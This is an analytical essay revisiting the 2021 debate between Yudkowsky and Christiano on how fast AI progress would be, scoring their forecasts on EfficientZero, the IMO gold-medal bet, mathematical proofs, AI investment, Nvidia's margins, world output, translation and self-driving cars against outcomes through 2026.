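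Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, recommended Yudkowsky's measure for a similar reason. Doubling a score may be easy in one game and very hard in another, but halving the practice needed means the same thing in every game.

Yudkowsky first compared EfficientZero's 100,000 "frames" with the 200 million used by MuZero, which suggested a gain of up to 2,000 times. But the 100,000 were actions, equal to 400,000 frames, and MuZero had reached much higher scores with its 200 million. Ye and colleagues claimed to use 500 times less data than DQN, which was then more than six years old. A 500-fold gain between February 2015 and November 2021 is a doubling about every nine months. Dorner had found doubling times of 10 to 18 months on a larger set of Atari games, including harder ones, so this was fast but not wildly so.

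The pseudonymous AI writer gwern made a better estimate in the discussion under their own forum post about the paper, *EfficientZero* (2021). Gwern read MuZero's score off a graph as about 50% and EfficientZero's as about 190%, assumed that MuZero would keep improving in proportion to practice, and guessed that it would need 3.8 times as many frames to match EfficientZero. The widely repeated fourfold figure is therefore a ratio of scores, and it is too low if MuZero's learning would have slowed down. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not measured the gain because the longer runs were too expensive.

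### Christiano's answer

Before Christiano saw Gwern's estimate, he asked whether anyone had tuned MuZero for tiny amounts of data, how fast the record on this test had been rising, and how much work had gone into it. The next day he pointed out that MuZero had never held the record, which belonged to SPR, from a much smaller academic group. He thought that just combining SPR with MuZero's search would have beaten both, and that academics hadn't done it because MuZero was hard to implement.

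He guessed that sample efficiency had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and then fourfold with EfficientZero. If SPR was better than MuZero, the second figure should be higher and the third lower. On Gwern's assumption, EfficientZero's gain over SPR was about 2.8 times. Dorner's trend predicts a gain of 1.9 to 3 times over the 16 months between the two systems.

Christiano suspected that EfficientZero's true gain over MuZero was more than fourfold, and he counted eight games in which progress was large and much faster than before. But he denied that his view had to "defy or excuse" such a jump, as Yudkowsky had put it, because it had never ruled jumps out. If DeepMind had made a serious effort on this test after MuZero and failed, Christiano would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

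Ngo asked why DeepMind wouldn't have made that effort, since it cared about both Atari and sample efficiency. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind found this particular test uninteresting. He argued that learning a game from nothing in two hours is mostly a matter of learning to see, which people can already do when they pick up a controller.

Evidence on this arrived almost at once. Beth Barnes said a friend at DeepMind had told her that the laboratory tried comparing states before it was focused on data efficiency, found that it didn't help with plentiful data, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published similar work within days. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added several such objectives to MuZero and tested it on Procgen, a set of Atari-like games whose levels change each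 time. SPR's objective raised the average score on new levels from 0.50 to 0.64. With a related objective, MuZero matched its old final score after 10 million frames instead of 30 million, a directly measured threefold gain in data efficiency. Ankesh Anand, who had helped to lead the work on SPR, did this research while visiting DeepMind, so one of the idea's inventors had brought it there.

### What size of jump?

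On 5 November Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. He had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming at least a tenfold gain, and perhaps far more. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky should have dropped the claim if the yearly gains were 4x, 2x and 4x, but not if they were 4x, 2x and 100x.

Christiano's first two guesses amount to 1.5 doublings a year. The table shows how many years ahead of trend a gain within a single year would be at that rate and at the two ends of Dorner's range.

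| Gain in one year | Christiano's guessed rate | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.3 years ahead | 0.7 years ahead | 2 years ahead |
| 10 times | 1.2 years ahead | 1.8 years ahead | 4 years ahead |
| 100 times | 3.4 years ahead | 4.5 years ahead | 9 years ahead |

Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, since he had at first expected a gain of 10 to 100 times. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years, roughly the time since MuZero, was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Dorner's trend supports this, since it implies a gain of 2.5 to 5.3 times over two years. In the discussion under Gwern's post, Dorner called the result a bit more than expected for that year but not extremely off-trend.

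Yudkowsky also said that a tenfold gain was not essential to his view. He thought disaster was more likely to begin when some innovation made a previously impossible step possible but expensive. In the story he was drafting, a paper reports what looks like a 20% improvement, but another project uses the idea to build a system that can keep learning as it runs. A forecaster watching sample efficiency on Atari would see almost nothing unusual. The EfficientZero result therefore does little to undermine his view, but a large gain on the test would also have supported it less than he first suggested.

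On 26 November Christiano listed three points in his favor: the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind had not cared much about the test. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point". He admitted that he had rushed to share exciting news without allowing for how authors present their results. He added that, if his view was right, Christiano would win small points most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

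Christiano deserves some credit for predicting DeepMind's priorities before Barnes reported back, though he gave his prediction only even odds. The credit is small because nobody had measured the gain. DeepMind's lack of interest also gives Yudkowsky's view some support, since the best-funded laboratory in the field had tried a simple, valuable change and put it aside. He had said on the first evening that the line of research leading to dangerous AI might be neglected in this way.

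### How crowded the field was

Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. He ranked several areas by how much work went into them, starting with the least crowded:

1. learning Atari games from little data
2. language modelling in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
4. language modelling in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

He expected anything close to transformative AI to lie far beyond the end of this list. Even language modelling in 2021 was, by his estimate, 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. The ranking depends on how one draws the boundaries of each field, but it let him say what would count against his view. He said that a big application of AI that came from clever insights in an uncrowded area would falsify his view if it occurred close to transformative AI. A single example would seriously challenge it even if it occurred a few factors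 of ten short of transformative AI.

He then applied this to EfficientZero. If it turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning work for robots, he would be "actually for real surprised rather than 10% surprised". He was betting against that because much larger teams, at laboratories with over $100 million in funding, were working on robotics.

Yudkowsky objected, fairly, that if EfficientZero was weak evidence because Atari earned no money, then the many smooth graphs that seemed to favour Christiano were weak evidence too, since most of the tests they tracked weren't profitable either. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and offered to bet on any area of AI that Yudkowsky chose.

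### What became of the method

The original EfficientZero was badly suited to robots because a robot's joints can move by any amount, while an Atari joystick has at most 18 settings. Ye and colleagues worked around this by allowing five settings per joint and testing only simple simulated machines. With a seven-joint arm, the system would have had 78,125 combinations to search.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed that limit by searching over a small sample of possible movements. It beat DreamerV3, a leading general method, on 50 of 66 tasks, including simulated control from camera images. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) both named EfficientZero V2 as the best method on Atari 100k.

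*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and others, 2023) describes BBF, a system that did nearly as well as EfficientZero without planning. BBF beat the human testers at 12 games, compared with EfficientZero's 14. Its scores are averages over 50 training runs per game, whereas EfficientZero's come from three, and in Asterix those three ranged from 15,000 to 43,000 points. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), BBF succeeded mainly because it used a larger network and trained more on each observation, and SPR's objective was among the smaller contributions.

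Researchers were still using the test in late 2026, and some games remained far from solved. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of four programs reached about 15% of the human score in Alien.

The event that would have surprised Christiano does not appear to have happened. The best-known robot-learning systems of the following years, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), combined large pretrained models with human demonstrations. Developers of leading language models did adopt reinforcement learning, but their published methods do not use EfficientZero's learned simulator. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they tried tree search while developing R1 and had trouble making it work at scale. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so some may have drawn on EfficientZero without disclosing it. But the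 systems that came closest to general AI by 2026 grew out of language modelling, already a far more crowded field in 2021, rather than the MuZero line that Yudkowsky had considered central.

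## The International Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano kept offering to bet on any area of AI that Yudkowsky chose, and they eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals.

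### From a benchmark to the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who were looking for something to bet on, turned to mathematics on 21 September 2021 while discussing Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would cross the human range faster and faster. Christiano asked for a domain in which to test the prediction, and Yudkowsky wanted one with a scale like Elo. Cotra suggested MATH, a dataset of 12,500 school competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published that March. Christiano then offered to predict how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist, so that Yudkowsky could bet against his figure.

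Yudkowsky wouldn't bet that MATH performance would improve faster than Christiano expected, which surprised Cotra. He said he wouldn't necessarily predict a break in a trend that already had two years of data behind it, and he feared that Christiano's default forecast would be the same as his own. Cotra asked whether six benchmarks would suit him better than one. They didn't agree on terms for either bet.

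He might well have won. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. Among the people they tested, a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Extrapolating from the sizes of their models, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

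In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had helped to create the MATH benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on it in each of the next four years. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%. It did so by writing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt at each problem, it scored 33.6%.

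The forecasters had expected a gain of about 13 points a year, so Minerva was nearly three years ahead of their schedule, or a year and a half counting only one attempt per problem. Extrapolating from model size was far less accurate. But Christiano never gave a figure for MATH, so the result doesn't show how wrong he would have been. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, better than the gold medallist, which left little room for improvement on the test.

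### The terms

The Olympiad came up again in November 2021, when readers were discussing the published chats. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if shocking headlines about theorem proving appeared in 2023 and an AI then met the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The challenge, which researchers proposed in 2019, called for an openly released AI that could win a gold medal, writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When someone told Yudkowsky that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8%, he said his own probability was at least 16%.

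Christiano first put the probability of a gold medal at 4%, based on his memory of the contest from 2008. Then he looked through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover taking each one. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in the remaining two. He had forgotten how often four complete solutions are enough for gold, as they were in four of the ten contests. A program might also get lucky with the choice of problems, since some geometry problems and inequalities can be solved mechanically. He raised his probability of a gold medal to 8% and kept 4% for a separate claim about the hardest problem.

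Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved two Olympiad problems. He and Yudkowsky staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

| Claim about the Olympiads of 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is good enough for gold | 8% | 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |
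| An AI is good enough only for bronze or silver | about 20% | no figure |

Christiano's gold-medal claim required an AI built before the contest and "able to get a gold (under time controls etc. of grand challenge)". He did not require an open release. His second claim was that "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem", normally problem 6. Problem 3 counted instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule.

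The deadline was slightly unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano's final version required a program built before that year's Olympiad in July. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market on the bet, was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success. Christiano explained on the market's page that he had used the Grand Challenge's definition when fixing the terms, and that Yudkowsky had not clarified further.

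Several readers thought both men's forecasts were too low. One put the chance of gold at 30%. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, objected that Christiano's probabilities for winning gold and for solving the hardest problem were too close together. He argued that a geometry solver might earn 14 points by itself, and that on the 2015 exam a specialised program could score 35 without making any progress on problem 6, which was combinatorics. Christiano partly agreed.

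### What a gold medal would count for

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If none did, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be

(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.1

On a log₂ scale, Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none did. A reader who began at even odds between them should move to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor after a gold medal, and it would take seven or eight failures in similar bets to cancel that shift. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could claim more credit by naming a higher probability in advance, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

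Christiano first wrote that the winner's views should get correspondingly more weight. When a reader objected that a factor of two was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, he moved the claim to a footnote and accepted that not updating much would be reasonable.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (his term here for a fast one) from 30% to 50%. The second change raises the odds from 3:7 to even, a factor of 2.3. So before the event, he thought a gold medal would be evidence for the sudden view as well as for faster progress.

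But Christiano listed several questions that the bet would do little to settle. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields. There was also no trend to extrapolate, and both men were optimistic about similar methods. They had looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction too, but had found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

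### Silver in 2024

AI succeeded at geometry first, as the readers had expected. In January 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a program that derives everything it can from the given facts. If the program doesn't reach the goal, the language model suggests a point or line to add to the diagram, and the program tries again. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reports that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Gold medallists had averaged 25.9, the previous program solved 10, and GPT-4 solved none. By April, other researchers had raised the record to 27 by adding an older algebraic method.

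AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in July 2024, was more general. It writes proofs in Lean, and its training resembles AlphaZero's, with proof steps in place of moves. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs. Lean checked each one, and AlphaProof trained on the successful ones, which improved its later searches. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

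Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems in that month's Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions for Google DeepMind (2024). The score would have been enough for gold in four of the ten contests Christiano had reviewed, but the systems did not keep to the contest's time limits. They needed up to three days for some problems, as a reader noted in *AI achieves silver medal standard*. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

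AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved the other three, including problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. By the usual standard, an AI had solved the hardest problem. Christiano's rule instead counted problem 3 as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Combinatorics happened to be still hard for machines, and the systems failed on both combinatorics problems, so by his rule an AI had not solved the hardest problem.

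### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. According to the statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had earned the same score of 35 points, the threshold for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

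Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that the Olympiad's organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered officially and had arranged its own marking. The newspaper Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called Google's solutions "astonishing in many respects". Five human contestants did better, with full marks.

Google's model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them before answering. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Google as saying that it also trained the model with new reinforcement-learning methods on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on approaching the Olympiad.

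Yudkowsky had won the bet. Neither company released its model or wrote its proofs in Lean, both of which the Grand Challenge had required. One commenter under Christiano's post thought at first that OpenAI's result didn't quite meet the bet's terms. Another commenter later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have published a verdict.

Christiano's 4% forecast did better. Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and neither model solved it. Yudkowsky had not given a probability, so the two cannot be compared by score.

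The 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores for their models. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, could not help their models, and sent the solutions to the organisers for marking. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. It also quotes the American investor Deedy Das, who said he gave the problems to four other leading systems and all of them scored the full 42 points. If so, an outsider could get a perfect score from several companies' models a year after the best experimental ones had missed a problem.

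### A surprise about speed or about smoothness?

Yudkowsky's side can point out that he gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano had also said that their picture of the future was clear enough to give them "the right to be surprised" by a win, and that if he was wrong about this, his error bars were too narrow. The silver medal of 2024 does not help Christiano's forecast, because his probabilities for gold and for bronze or silver add up to 28%, which left a 72% chance that no AI would reach medal standard by 2025.

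Gradualists reply that the forecast was about a date. AI solved one more problem each year, scoring 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Soon after the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the gold medals were a small step. The new models had not solved the hardest problem, and AlphaProof had already solved a very hard one the year before, so it wasn't clear that language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

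The three scores make progress look more regular than it was. They come from different papers and different kinds of system, and the first took days to achieve while the second took hours. General-purpose language models improved much faster than the scores suggest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, put the best of these models at two problems out of six on that year's American olympiad. Within months, two experimental models solved five out of six at the IMO.

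OpenAI also measured progress by how long top human contestants need for the problems a model can solve. It estimated that this time had risen from about 0.1 minutes on an earlier test of school arithmetic to one minute on MATH, ten on a harder American competition and a hundred at the Olympiad. Minerva got half of MATH right in June 2022 and the gold medals came three years later, so the time grew tenfold every eighteen months. A forecaster who expected tenfold growth every three years would have predicted gold for 2028, and would have been wrong by three years even if progress had been perfectly smooth.

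So the result could discredit Christiano's estimate of the speed of progress without discrediting his belief that progress is smooth. The likelihood ratio of 2 can't be credited to Yudkowsky's belief in jumps alone, because it reflects everything that went into the two forecasts, and he generally expected powerful AI sooner as well as more suddenly. Yudkowsky was also surprised, since he gave the outcome a 16% chance, and the reader who said 30% beat him by nearly as much as he beat Christiano.

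The gold medals fit Christiano's picture of a crowded field fairly well. Two rival companies reached the same score on the same five problems within days of each other, and neither had a secret method that put it ahead. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold* emphasised that both used general-purpose reasoning models, unlike the specialised systems of earlier years. In 2022 Christiano had called theorem proving a neglected area, but by 2025 the relevant area was training reasoning models, and every leading AI company was working on it.

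This also weakens the case for the update Christiano had planned. He had said that a gold medal would suggest that AI advances through engineering effort on particular problems "rather than a slow march of smooth ML scaling". A specialised prover that appeared suddenly would have been strong evidence for the role of such engineering. Large language models with more reinforcement learning are closer to ordinary scaling, although Google did put some effort into the Olympiad specifically, through extra training and tips. Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% seems too much.

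Christiano had suggested a side bet that bears more directly on jumps. He thought that if an AI won gold, there was only a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to leap past human level, would say at least 50%. The first AIs to win gold solved five. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50%, he would have given a gold medal without a perfect score a probability of 0.16 × 0.5 = 8%, compared with Christiano's 0.08 × 0.8 = 6.4%. The ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would have been 1.25 instead of 2. But Yudkowsky never took up the offer, so the 50% is only Christiano's guess at his opinion.

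### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. On the day of AlphaProof's silver medal, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that the contest was "child's play" compared with research, where an advance can take a person months or years. A year later Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University who was visiting Google DeepMind, thought AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open problems.

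The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous of those. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. If θ is the smallest number such that none of the relevant zeros has a real part above it, then the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is wrong by at most roughly

*x*^θ

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that θ is 1/2. If he was right, the error for *x* = 10²⁰ is around 10¹⁰ at most. If θ were 0.9, the error could be as large as 10¹⁸. For more than a century and a half, nobody could prove that θ was any smaller than 1.

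The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that θ is below 1. AI proved it in 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that on 21 November two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

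On the measure θ, this is an enormous discontinuity. The old trend was flat, so the formula for years ahead of trend divides by zero, as it did for the median scores in protein structure prediction. The quasi-Riemann proof was a precursor, but it became public only shortly before the full result. A gradualist can answer that θ is a poor measure of ability, because a mathematician or a program can get much better at number theory without changing θ. The Olympiad scores had shown AI's mathematical ability rising for two years before θ changed.

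The proof also makes it possible to estimate how long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics. The table uses two starting points, a 50% score on the MATH benchmark and the Olympiad silver medal, and repeats the estimates for chess and Go.

| Task | Strong amateur | Better than the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, on ordinary computers | 1985 to 1990 | 2006 | 16 to 21 years |
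| Go | 2008 or 2009 | 2016 or 2017 | 7 to 9 years |
| Mathematics, from half marks on MATH | June 2022 | November 2026 | 4.4 years |
| Mathematics, from Olympiad silver | July 2024 | November 2026 | 2.3 years |

The earlier starting point gives the fairer comparison, because an Olympiad medallist is much rarer among students than a strong amateur is among chess players. Counting from the silver medal therefore leaves out some of the earlier progress.

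The point at which AI overtakes people is less definite in mathematics than in a game, because mathematicians have no ratings and don't play matches. Alpöge also contributed to the proof. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The mathematician Kit Yates still saw the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares it to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that no professional had expected. The result is already beyond human reach in one respect. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable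 travesty of slop".

From either starting point, AI crossed the range faster in mathematics than in Go, and faster in Go than in chess. Yudkowsky predicted this, but Christiano had also expected the later crossings to be faster. Yudkowsky foresaw the stalemate. He said that someone would go back and collect the times, he would point out that they were getting shorter, and Christiano would reply that he had expected the trend to continue. Christiano offered to forecast the time from median student to medallist, which might have prevented the stalemate, but he never gave a number. Counting from Minerva, AI took two years to reach the silver medal, or three to reach a gold within the contest's time limits.

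## The signs each side named in 2021, checked in 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed terms for only one bet, on the Olympiad, but in 2021 they named many other observations that would favour one view or the other before any takeoff. On 21 September, Christiano and colleagues discussed how to score them. Yudkowsky suggested that both men say roughly where they thought AI was going over the next three years, and that somebody review their predictions afterwards. If one of them had given the other's prediction a thumbs-up, its success would count for neither.

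### Investment

A week earlier, Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about how crowded the AI field would become. Christiano thought the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions before the critical period, largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he doubted that bureaucracies would let AI earn enough to attract so much money.

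On 21 September Yudkowsky gave spending thresholds. He would begin to be surprised if the world ended with more invested in powerful AI than a chip factory costs. Spending above $50 billion on particular megaprojects would start to suggest that the world looked a little like Christiano's. Spending of $10 trillion would favour Christiano's view by perhaps 20 to 1, unless Yudkowsky was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. Christiano, who had already seen that figure, said he expected the whole effort, including chips and data centres, to cost about $10 trillion.

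Spending has probably passed the lower threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 capital spending of five companies at up to $828 billion, ranging from $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, to $220 billion at Amazon. These totals cover many sites and some things unrelated to AI, such as warehouses and rockets. If a megaproject means a single training run, no company has disclosed one that cost anywhere near $50 billion. But Yudkowsky asked for only a weak update at this level, and each company's programme is large enough to justify one.

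Christiano had also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their total for 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, so their spending is growing about 1.7 times a year, which is very fast but far short of tenfold. Capital spending isn't research spending, but most of it buys the computers that AI research needs.

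Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Much of the money is therefore a bet on future profit. Christiano said that low growth of AI overall would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but revenue has grown quickly. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic alone had an estimated revenue run-rate of $80 billion a year.

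### Nvidia

Nvidia designs the graphics processors that developers use to train most AI models. On 14 September 2021, Christiano said that the company sold them at ten times their cost because it was so far ahead of its rivals. He expected competition to erode this markup and Nvidia's shares to lag those of other companies exposed to AI, such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%, but said the loss made him like the bet more for the next year.

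Christiano was right for about a year. By September 2022 both companies' shares had fallen, Nvidia's by about two-fifths and TSMC's by somewhat less. Then demand for AI chips took off. From the day of the conversation to the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose more than eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Christiano's forecast turned out to be wrong, but Yudkowsky had not offered one of his own.

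The markup is harder to judge. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, so

price / production cost = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's company-wide markup has risen since 2021. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so Nvidia charged about 4 times its costs. In the quarter before the 2021 conversation, the margin was 64.8%, so it charged 2.8 times its costs. But gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in 2021, and Christiano was talking about machine-learning chips. A tenfold markup on those chips would require a margin of 90%.

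Nvidia can't now be earning the markup on AI chips that Christiano gave in 2021. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue. Even if the rest had earned no gross profit, the data-centre gross margin would have been about 80%, which means revenue of roughly 5 times costs. So either Christiano's figure was too high in 2021 or the markup on AI chips has fallen while the company's average markup has risen. Nvidia expected a gross margin of 71 to 72% in the following quarter, or revenue of about 3.5 times costs, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

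Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a tenfold markup sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish", since Christiano expects rivals to compete such advantages away. He also pointed out that TSMC had kept its lead even though its competitors were investing billions. A company that still charges four times its costs after five years of enormous demand gives that remark some support.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue also shows that revenue can jump. It grew from $2.9 billion in the quarter to October 2021 to $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023, or 28% a year. In the next quarter it reached $10.3 billion, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, and companies were rushing to buy chips. Over the full five years, revenue slightly more than doubled each year on average. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips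 would keep growing at enormous rates, but Yudkowsky thought this plausible too.

### World output

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before then. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own, provided AI had clearly caused the growth and the world wasn't just recovering from a pandemic.

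It has not happened. World output grew by between 3 and 4% in every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, which in January 2026 forecast 3.3% growth for that year. The $828 billion that the five companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 0.7% of world output.

Both views allow for the lack of a visible acceleration by 2026. Christiano thought that making and designing hardware and software would account for 10 to 20% of output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI, so the acceleration he expects is not yet due. If he would have given a visible acceleration by 2026 a 10% chance, its absence favours Yudkowsky only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

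### Translation and self-driving cars

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider whether, in 2024, Yudkowsky would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker could type at full speed. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead, a price of about one cent a word, and total revenue in the tens of millions of dollars a year. He expected the method to be boring, a big language model with extra training on translated text.

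Christiano was right about the quality and largely right about the method. In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2024 evaluation, Tom Kocmi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, was among the best systems in nine of 11 language pairs. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting between English and Italian speech. At OpenAI's launch prices, GPT-4o read and wrote text for a few thousandths of a cent per word, far less than he had guessed.

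Google's lead in machine translation was doubtful even in 2021. A reader of Shulman and Yudkowsky's conversation pointed to DeepL, a small German company whose translations he considered better than Google's. When another reader asked for evidence, the first found that published comparisons disagreed. Yudkowsky could cite DeepL as an example of a small team matching a giant, but it wouldn't contradict Christiano, who had called it quite plausible that ten competent people could do much better than Google Translate.

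Yudkowsky also thought that good translation should be within reach, so its arrival is not evidence for either man's view. He had said he would be much more impressed if it significantly increased labour mobility and contributed to world output. The growth figures show no sign of that.

Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. In 2024, Tesla's product called Full Self-Driving required a person to stay ready to take over, and Waymo's driverless service was open to the public in only three metropolitan areas. Christiano therefore gave the actual outcome a probability of 2/3 × 9/10 = 60%. Yudkowsky gave no figure, so this outcome doesn't show whose forecast was better either.

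### Ability without value

On 21 September Yudkowsky asked what would make Christiano think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Christiano's main answer was AI that "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". He admitted that defining this would take a lot of work.

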